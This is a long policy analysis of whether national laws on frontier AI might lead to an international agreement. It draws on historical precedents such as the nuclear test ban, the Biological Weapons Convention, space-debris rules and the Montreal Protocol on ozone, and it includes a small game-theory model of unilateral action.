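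The objection to the United States acting first and alone is that China would catch up. Amodei takes this seriously enough to oppose any pause and insist on export controls. Mowshowitz replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Trump's estimate supports this view. In September he said that the United States led China by "at least a year", and that some people put the lead at two years. But he drew the opposite conclusion and told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

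Others want to start with a treaty. In a 2025 paper, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed proposals for international agreements on AI safety and recommended what they call a conditional treaty. Governments would agree on a threshold of computing power above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because a pause would depend on the audits' findings, so governments could sign it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

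Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, drafted a much stricter agreement, also in 2025. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban the training of any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor training runs down to 10²². Governments would register the advanced chips that training requires, inspect how their owners used them, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence. The ban would start at one hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so it would cover models that every existing law permits.

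The draft argues that only an international halt would be effective, since a country that stopped alone would leave the others free to continue. It acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for one, and that new training methods could undermine limits on computing power. The second problem is serious for any agreement based on such limits, including the conditional treaty, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

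The conditional treaty's audits and its power to pause development resemble the FRONTIER Act's assessors and emergency orders, so an American statute could provide much of the treaty's detail. No national law resembles the Scher draft. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban has the same aim, but Congress would have to pass it before anyone could use it as a template.

The third camp wants few new rules at any level. The G20 expressed this view in the Carolina Principles, which it produced in September 2026 under American chairmanship. Trump goes further and has called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax. When company leaders asked for a slowdown that month, he wrote that such regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported. He sees AI as a contest with China that only one country can win.

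The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September the White House released an accord signed by Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. The companies' agreement to outside audits weakens the argument that the FRONTIER Act's audits would ruin them.

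### Europe's attempt after the midterms

According to voter surveys, concern about AI and data centres helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November. The EU then renewed its push for a global pact, Uuk reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw working with Congress as a chance to discuss global rules but thought it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to recur.

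The midterms may help less than the EU hopes. Congress can pass laws and fund offices, but the president negotiates for the United States, and Trump remains in office until January 2029. A sympathetic Congress could order negotiations, as Liccardo and Kiley propose, but presidents have often treated such orders as advice, and Trump could veto the bill.

Governments other than the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have produced only general commitments. UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026) notes that neither country joined a proposal for control over AI that other world leaders made on 22 September. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share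 warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, in which financial officials from large economies agree on standards that each country then puts into its own law. A similar board for AI could use national statutes directly, without needing a treaty.

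Javadi thought in 2024 that the UN might adopt an ambitious binding treaty that the leading AI powers would refuse to join, as the nuclear powers have refused to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That September, UN members instead adopted the non-binding Global Digital Compact. Javadi's point about membership still holds, because an agreement without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that build frontier models.

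### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits which AI models companies may build.

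A hotline is more modest than a treaty, but it gives the American and Chinese governments a reason to agree on what counts as an incident. American negotiators could take a definition from the FRONTIER Act or California's law, which both include unauthorised access to a model and loss of control over it. China has no equivalent definition for frontier models, so the definition of an incident is probably the American text most likely to enter a bilateral agreement.

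Rivalry between the United States and China is the main obstacle to going further. At the summit Trump said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up." Chinese officials suspect that safety rules are a way to hold their country back. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's plan combines an invitation to cooperate with tighter limits on the chips China can buy.

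Both governments have nevertheless said they want to avoid AI accidents, and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Kumari (2026) suggests in *AI slow down* that countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a race. That risk gives the EU a reason to seek an agreement soon.

### Which routes are open

Copying existing text is the most available route from national AI laws to an international agreement. The federal bill in the United States already copies state law, and a government that wants to impose duties on frontier developers can copy either a European text or an American one. The two texts set different main thresholds, so negotiators would have to choose one or drop the threshold, as COPUOS dropped the 25-year limit on how long dead satellites may stay in orbit. China's measures are a less likely model for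 democracies because political censorship is so central to them.

It is partly uncertain whether the AI Act will have a Brussels effect, leading companies to follow EU rules outside the EU. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Companies have little reason to repeat safety tests for each market, so the testing the Act requires should also benefit users elsewhere. But a company can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, or easily keep separate paperwork for different markets, as Anthropic does with its two safety frameworks. A Chinese developer that does not sell in Europe has nothing to gain by complying.

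Conditions on the supply of chips look promising because American companies design most of the advanced chips that developers use for training. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule under which companies in most countries could buy large numbers of these chips only if they met American security standards. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before companies had to comply. The rule was meant mainly to keep chips and models from China, and did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The United States could require such tests from buyers in friendly countries. It cannot do this with China for now, because it can set conditions only for customers it is willing to supply.

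On 12 June the Commerce Department also issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought their protections against cyberattacks were inadequate. Lieu calls this improvising with "a blunt trade instrument" and presents the Kill Switch Act as the remedy. The episode showed that one government can cut off a model that customers in many countries use. Other governments might therefore want to negotiate a say in such decisions.

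No treaty sets rules for frontier models, so countries cannot regulate them by reinterpreting an existing one. The remaining routes depend on politics. DeSombre found that companies that accept regulation at home usually want their foreign rivals to be regulated too. American AI companies' main foreign rivals are Chinese, and export controls can hold them back without a treaty. Amodei supports both a treaty and export controls, but a company that wanted only protection from competition would get it sooner through the chip bills. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* on 1 December that Amodei's domestic proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

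### Evidence of influence so far

National laws on frontier models have come before any international agreement, but international discussion of the risks began earlier. In November 2023, before the EU or California had passed its law, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In 2025, California's SB 53 made much the same commitment a legal requirement for the largest developers. If a future treaty requires published frameworks, the idea could have come from Seoul instead of California.

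Distinctive numbers in a treaty would be better evidence of which law it drew on. Examples are the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the American threshold of 10²⁶, and a definition of catastrophe that starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the thresholds could change before any treaty is drafted, because the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold and the Commission can change the European one.

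There are no negotiating records to examine yet. If Congress ordered talks with China, its instructions would provide the same kind of evidence that the 1992 law left in the White House's files on nuclear testing. The clearest statements of intent so far come from EU officials, who say they want a global pact but have not said whether the AI Act should be its model.

Two influences other than national laws could also lead to an international agreement, and both are already visible. The first is a shared alarm. The Hugging Face attack alarmed several governments at once, and a worse incident could produce an agreement faster than any statute, as Chernobyl did on nuclear liability. The second is the few companies that advise governments on both sides of the Atlantic. If American and European rules on outside evaluators become similar, the companies' own practices may be the reason.

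## When a national law leads to an agreement, and when it does not

Of the eight cases, only frontier AI has national laws but no international agreement on the same danger. In the other seven, an international text followed the national measure within two to fourteen years. The table pairs each national measure with the later text closest to it.

| National measure | Main route | Years until the international text | Binding? | Who stayed out |
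|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act on reactor accidents, 1957 (US statute) | Precedent, with pressure from reactor exporters | 3 (Paris Convention, 1960) | Yes | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 (US statute) | Supply condition | 14 (Warsaw statement, 1992) | No | China, as a supplier, until 2004; India, Pakistan and Israel, as buyers |
| Nuclear testing moratorium, 1992 (US statute) | Bargaining, with a deadline | 4 (test ban treaty, 1996) | Yes, but not in force | India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; the United States and China never ratified |
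| Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 (US presidential decision) | Bargaining | 2 (Biological Weapons Convention, 1972) | Yes | Few states, but the Soviet Union joined and cheated |
| NIH guidelines on genetic engineering, 1976 (condition of US grants) | Copying | 10 (OECD recommendation, 1986) | No | Countries outside the OECD |
| NASA debris standard, 1995 (US agency guidelines) | Copying | 7 (IADC guidelines, 2002) | No | No major space agency, but many operators ignored the limit |
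| Space resources act, 2015 (US statute) | Reinterpreting a treaty | 5 (Artemis Accords, 2020) | No | Russia and China |
| EU AI Act, 2024, and California's SB 53, 2025 | Copying or market access | None yet on frontier models | – | – |

The three treaties came fastest, two to four years after the national measures, but the short gaps are a reason to doubt that the measures caused them, because officials or diplomats were already working on all three subjects when the United States acted. The clearest cases of copying, the NIH containment levels and NASA's 25-year limit, took ten and seven years to appear in an international text, and neither text was binding. The length of the gap also depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from the 2010 American guidance on DNA screening, the ISO standard that resembles it came fourteen years later, in 2024.

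### Six conditions

Six features of a national measure, or of its setting, might make an agreement more likely:

- The country controls a supply or market that others need.
- Its own companies want foreign rivals to follow the same rule.
- Other governments can copy the rule and check whether states obey it.
- The law orders the government to negotiate, or contains a reciprocity clause.
- Rival countries can comply cheaply.
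- A forum for talks or a shocking event is at hand.

National rules spread most easily while the country that made them controlled a supply others needed. American inspection terms spread while the United States had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium, but by the time Congress demanded full-scope safeguards, customers had begun to find other suppliers. Treaties can also follow without such control. The United States had no export it could withhold to make France and China stop nuclear testing or the Soviet Union give up biological weapons, yet treaties on both subjects followed.

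Companies that already pay to comply with a rule sometimes lobby to extend it abroad. General Electric did so on bribery, and American makers of synthetic DNA now want a law that binds their competitors. Reactor makers and space-mining companies instead wanted foreign governments to recognise rights they already had at home, which is easier to achieve because foreign companies usually want the same rights. In the weapons cases, the armed forces and the laboratories mattered more than companies. They had either lost interest in the weapons or, like the nuclear laboratories, received money in return. In all these cases, those who bore the burden of the national measure had stopped fighting it by the time of the agreement. This is a weaker condition than wanting to bind rivals, and it holds in more cases.

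Governments can easily copy a number or a label, as they did with the 25-year limit and the P1 to P4 laboratory levels. They can also reach an agreement that nobody can check, as they did on biological weapons. Verification matters more once an agreement exists. Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the IAEA and to the body that enforces the 1993 chemical weapons ban. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024; first published in 2019) gives the chemical weapons body about 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million, against three staff for the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspections can also stop, as they did in 2022 when Russia halted them under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next year.

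Congress has several times ordered presidents to negotiate, with mixed results. Its 1992 deadline for a test ban shaped American policy, and the negotiators met it. Its 1978 order to seek common rules on nuclear exports had little visible effect for more than a decade. The 1989 order on sea turtles led to a binding convention in only one of two regions. Such an order makes American diplomats raise the subject but gives other governments no reason to agree.

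Easy compliance helped in most of the cases, including the Artemis Accords, which required little of signatories with no plans to mine, and the 1992 rule on nuclear exports, which by then threatened few sales. But a rule that is easy to follow may change very little. *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries* (Greaker, Golombek and Hoel, 2018) describes a model by the economist Scott Barrett in which countries join or leave a climate treaty purely out of self-interest. A demanding treaty attracts few members, because any member can leave, avoid the cost and still benefit from the others' efforts.

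Shocking events explain the timing of agreements better than their content. India's 1974 nuclear test brought the nuclear suppliers together but did not get them to agree on full-scope safeguards, and only a narrow American pledge followed Russia's 2021 anti-satellite missile test. Standing forums also have a mixed record. The Conference on Disarmament wrote the test ban treaty but could not adopt it, and COPUOS ended its 2026 session without an agreed report. Interested governments and agencies often did better by setting up their own small groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the IADC.

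None of the six conditions holds in all seven completed cases, though cheap compliance comes closest. Control of a supply matters mainly for goods and technology that countries trade.

### When acting first weakens a later deal

Only one of the eight cases, the 1992 testing law, includes a reciprocity clause, but economic theory offers a stronger argument for one. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel 1991) models a country that cuts pollution by more than its own interest requires. Other countries then have less reason to cut, so total pollution falls by less than that country's extra cut. If the countries later negotiate, total pollution can end up higher than if that country had waited. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmentalists to push their government to act alone (quoted in Brandt 2003, *Unilateral actions*).

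In a small example, two states each choose how much effort, a₁ and a₂, to put into reducing a shared danger, and A is the total. Each state gets 10A − A²/2, minus the square of its own effort. The first part is the benefit of the total effort, which both states enjoy whoever makes it, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The square is the burden on the state, which rises faster as the state does more.

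If the states act separately, each adds effort until the benefit it gets from one more unit, 10 − A, equals the cost of that unit, which is twice its own effort. Each then chooses 2.5. If they decide together, they count the benefit to both, so 2(10 − A) must equal twice each state's effort, and each chooses 3.33. Both states gain from the joint deal, so both sign it.

| | Effort of state 1 | Effort of state 2 | Total effort | State 1 gets | State 2 gets |
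|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts separately | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| Equal joint deal | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| State 1 fixes its effort at 4 by law | 4 | 2 | 6 | 26 | 38 |
| Unequal deal after the law | 4.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 26.9 | 38.3 |

If state 1 passes a law that fixes its effort at 4, state 2's best response is to drop to 2. State 2 then gets 38, more than the 33.33 it would get from the equal deal, so it refuses to sign. Total effort rises by only 1 unit, although state 1 has added 1.5. *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, by Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, gives the general rule for payoffs of this form. For every unit the leader adds, the follower cuts its own effort by b/(b + c) units, where b measures how quickly the benefit of extra effort declines and c how quickly its cost rises. In the example b is 1 and c is 2, so the follower cuts a third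 of a unit for every unit the leader adds.

Some agreement is still possible. If state 1 rose to 4.2 and state 2 returned to 2.5, both would do slightly better than under the law alone, but state 1 would bear most of the cost. In this example, acting first does more to worsen the leader's terms than to prevent a deal.

A reciprocity clause restores the equal deal. Suppose the law lets state 1 go back to 2.5 unless state 2 signs. State 2 can then expect only 31.25 if it refuses, compared with 33.33 if it signs. The threat is believable because state 1 gets 26 while it acts alone and would get 31.25 by going back to 2.5.

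Real governments may find it harder to carry out the threat. In Hoel's model the leader acts alone because it values its own cuts for reasons beyond the ordinary costs and benefits, and a country like that will not want to undo them. Public feeling strong enough to pass a unilateral law can therefore make the law hard to repeal when other countries fail to respond. Similarly, when China tested a nuclear weapon in 1993, breaking Clinton's condition for the American halt, the United States still did not resume testing.

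Laboratory evidence only partly supports conditional promises. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018) reports a game in which one leader and three followers contributed to a common fund. The leader's promise to give more if the others did raised contributions when it was credible and when keeping it made a substantial difference to the followers. Both effects were significant only if the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. Underdal, in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, estimated that any emission cut by one major emitter would lower costs for everyone, but apparently not by enough to change policy significantly elsewhere.

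Hoel's model also leaves out several ways a leader can encourage other countries to act. Schwerhoff and colleagues count three effects of leadership that make other countries do less and six that make them do more. Followers can use technology the leader has developed, learn from its policies and see what those policies actually cost. They may also take the leader's action as a signal that the effort is worthwhile, respond in kind, or imitate it because it seems the proper way to behave. Schwerhoff and colleagues think the positive effects may well outweigh the negative ones, but acknowledge that most of the effects are hard to measure. They expect leaders to have the most influence if they are good at developing policies or technology, are credible abroad and resemble the countries they hope to persuade.

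In the 2018 article, Hoel, Greaker and Golombek repeat Hoel's earlier point that other states are likely to respond to a more ambitious country by doing less. They think the most promising way for a small country to influence others is research that lowers those countries' costs. In the example, such research makes the second state's effort cheaper, so it chooses to do more whatever the first state does.

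Brandt argues that a government that discovers a precaution is cheap can convince others more easily by adopting it than by saying so. The government may prefer to hide the low cost, however, because other countries do more when they believe its costs are high. Adoption convinces others if costs are similar across countries and nobody can check them in another way. Brandt adds that the country most likely to go first is the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so it will often be disappointed.

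The model fits dangers that one country's effort reduces for everyone, such as pollution or an engineered pandemic. It fits trade rules less closely, although the country that acts first can lose in another way, because another supplier may replace it. When the United States refused to fuel India's Tarapur reactors without full-scope safeguards, France took over the supply.

### A test on the ozone layer

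Governments protected the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation, after a national law and years of deadlock between two sides. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss from CFCs.

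In August 1977 the U.S. Congress added a section called "Ozone protection" to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to study ways to protect the ozone layer and report within 27 months, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*. The agency could also regulate substances that could reasonably be expected to harm the layer. Congress told the president to negotiate international agreements and to seek standards consistent with American ones.

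In March 1978 the EPA and two other agencies ordered an end to CFCs in all but essential spray products. They acted under older laws on toxic substances, food and drugs, so the ban did not depend on the 1977 amendments. Spray cans had accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and EPA (1993) calculated that the ban removed nearly half of the total. Many manufacturers had already switched away from CFCs, and consumers worried about the ozone layer had brought about much of that change. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that CFC emissions from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

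Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden also restricted CFCs before any international agreement, mainly because of public pressure at home, according to Jehn (2026). The European Community, which had large producers in Britain, France and West Germany, did less. In 1980 it froze production capacity and required a 30 percent cut in aerosol use. Its factories had plenty of spare capacity, so they could still produce more under the freeze.

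When talks on an ozone treaty began in 1982, each side proposed the rule it already had at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in sprays, and the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Either proposal would have required almost no change from its sponsors and a good deal from the other side. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore set no limits on CFCs, only a general duty to take appropriate measures and cooperate in research. National laws had contributed to this deadlock by giving each side a rule to defend.

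Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The finding made delay harder to defend, although negotiators did not treat it as proof because the cause of the loss was still uncertain.

American industry also changed its position in 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs under the 1977 amendments. The settlement gave the agency until November 1987 to decide on new rules. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, supported international limits, and DuPont, the largest producer, soon did the same. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that the companies preferred uniform international rules to the stricter American ones that otherwise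 seemed inevitable. Companies that developed substitutes could also expect to sell them abroad.

Researchers disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible. Pielke (2012) argues that innovation came before the treaty, and Jehn says that producers changed their minds only after finding substitutes. But DeSombre says that DuPont had stopped its research on most substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, after the Vienna Convention. Also in 1986, the Alliance said it expected no fully satisfactory alternatives "in the foreseeable future". In 1988, a year after the treaty, DuPont and the telephone company AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for several uses.

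The dates support DeSombre on electronics and food packaging. Pielke is right about spray cans, because other propellants were on sale before any government imposed a ban. DuPont's position in 1986 lay between the two accounts. It knew of promising chemicals and expected to need about five years to bring them to market if regulation made this worthwhile. Pielke also quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the relation between regulation and substitutes a "chicken-and-egg situation".

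Trade restrictions added pressure. Early in 1987, members of Congress introduced bills that would have limited imports from countries without comparable controls. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 then banned its members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and provided for similar limits on products containing them. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) attributes the treaty's success partly to its mixture of penalties and incentives.

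The United States and 22 other countries signed the Protocol at Montreal, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They agreed to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. The American government had asked for a cut of 95 percent, and the European Community had at first wanted little more than a freeze. The American rules were a precedent for the Protocol, but it did not copy their ban on sprays, nor did it adopt the European cap on capacity. It limited the total amount of CFCs, weighted by the damage each one did, and let each country decide which uses to give up.

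| Condition | In 1978 | In 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a supply or market | A large American market, but no serious threat to close it | Import bills in Congress and trade limits in the treaty |
| Companies want rivals bound | No | Yes, since September 1986 |
| Other governments can copy and check the rule | Easy to copy, but Europe preferred its own rule | A few large companies made most CFCs, so officials could count them |
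| Order to negotiate | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals can comply cheaply | For spray cans | For spray cans, with substitutes for other uses in prospect |
| Forum or shocking event | The UN Environment Programme had begun work | Treaty talks under way, and the ozone hole |

By 1987 the ozone case met all six conditions, at least in part. Congress's order to negotiate was in place throughout, so it cannot explain the timing of the agreement. The trade threats, the companies' change of position and the ozone hole were new, but they all came within about two years, so this case cannot show which mattered most. The 1977 statute contributed to one of these three developments by giving environmentalists grounds to sue.

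Ozone is not an independent test either, because DeSombre's account of why companies want rivals regulated draws partly on this case. DeSombre also calls the treaty "remarkably particular", because it concerned a few man-made chemicals with limited uses and the main producers could profit from the replacements. Acting alone was also worthwhile for the United States. The EPA later estimated that making the Protocol's cuts without other countries would bring the United States more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. When the gain is that large, a country will act whatever the others do, and the problem Hoel described is slight.

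The Protocol later succeeded in large part because of its design, not because of the original American laws. Members can speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against it and needs no new ratification. They used this power to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out of the main CFCs in rich countries by 1996. Every country has now ratified the Protocol, and 99 percent of the substances it controls are out of use, according to the International Science Council.

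### Which American rules spread

*Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre, 1995) also tests the argument about companies on a wider set of American rules, examining 13 laws that let the United States restrict imports from countries with weaker conservation standards. The history of these laws fits DeSombre's usual pattern, in which companies that must obey a standard join environmentalists in wanting it applied to foreign rivals. The title refers to an old story about bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit.

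DeSombre's 2000 book examines why the United States tries to spread some of its rules and not others, and why some of those attempts work. Stevis's review of the book, *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, reports that DeSombre found no case in which environmentalists or industry alone succeeded in starting such an attempt. The best predictor of success was a credible threat of trade restrictions combined with a dominant American share of the market in question. A threat was more credible if companies stood to gain from the restrictions, because they would press the government to impose them.

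Other countries were no more likely to accept an American rule that had a multilateral origin, which suggests that legitimacy had little influence. Their own environmental interests also explained little, though DeSombre accepts that the sample may hide this effect, because countries that agree with a rule adopt it without a dispute and so never appear among the contested cases. The most successful attempt concerned ozone, while the effort to change how other countries fished for tuna in their own waters failed.

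This evidence is better than a list of famous treaties because it includes rules that did not spread, but it covers one country with an unusually large market. Stevis doubts that smaller countries have the same experience, and criticises the book for treating government mainly as a channel for outside interests, when officials often have their own aims. The weapons cases support this criticism. No industry lobbied Nixon to renounce biological weapons, and the Clinton administration wanted a test ban partly to help extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

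### Objections to the comparison

International work often shaped national laws. Congress took the wording of the safeguards conditions in the 1978 export law from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Britain and the United States wrote their biological weapons statutes to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. Even on ozone, governments convened by the UN Environment Programme adopted a plan of action in Washington in March 1977, five months before Congress legislated. A national measure that appears to come first may be a response to earlier international work that drew less attention.

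National laws can also make a good agreement harder to reach. The rival CFC rules divided negotiators until 1985, and laws on space mining have committed several governments to a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that Russia rejects. A weak standard can be as hard to change as a disputed one. The IADC still allows satellites 25 years in orbit, three years after ESA moved to five. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) describes this as a general problem, using nuclear power and synthetic biology as examples. Early in a technology's life, states are too uncertain about its benefits and risks, and too unequal in their abilities, to agree on much. Agreement is easier later, but by then companies and officials have adapted to the existing rules, which become more binding but not much stricter. A country that legislates early may therefore fix a standard before anyone knows whether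 it is adequate.

The choice of cases also exaggerates how often national laws lead to agreements, because researchers trace treaties back to earlier national laws but rarely study laws that no other country followed. Rhodes and Kemp found that international law largely neglects several catastrophic risks, including solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up had released balloons there. A year later the UN Environment Assembly could not agree on a resolution about the subject. Counting cases like this would lower the success rate, but nobody has the complete list of national measures needed to calculate it.

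The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 may be another such case. Congress passed it that December as part of a defence law. The act requires the government to assess the danger from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and new technologies including AI. Officials must also write a strategy for protecting the population, test it in a national exercise and make recommendations to Congress. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on these risks in Spanish-speaking countries, called it the first detailed analysis of its kind by any nation and recommended that those countries consider similar laws.

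No other country appears to have copied the Act, although a similar statute in a small country could easily go unnoticed abroad. The Act meets few of the six conditions. Other governments could copy it cheaply, but its duties fall on federal agencies, so no company has a reason to want foreign rivals bound by it. It offers other countries no supply or market in return, and it does not order the president to seek an agreement. The Sendai Framework, a non-binding agreement on disasters that UN members adopted in 2015, also already covered part of the subject. In it, governments promised to assess the risks they face and plan for them. Four years is too soon to call the Act a failure, since the treaty on foreign bribery came twenty years after the American law on the subject.
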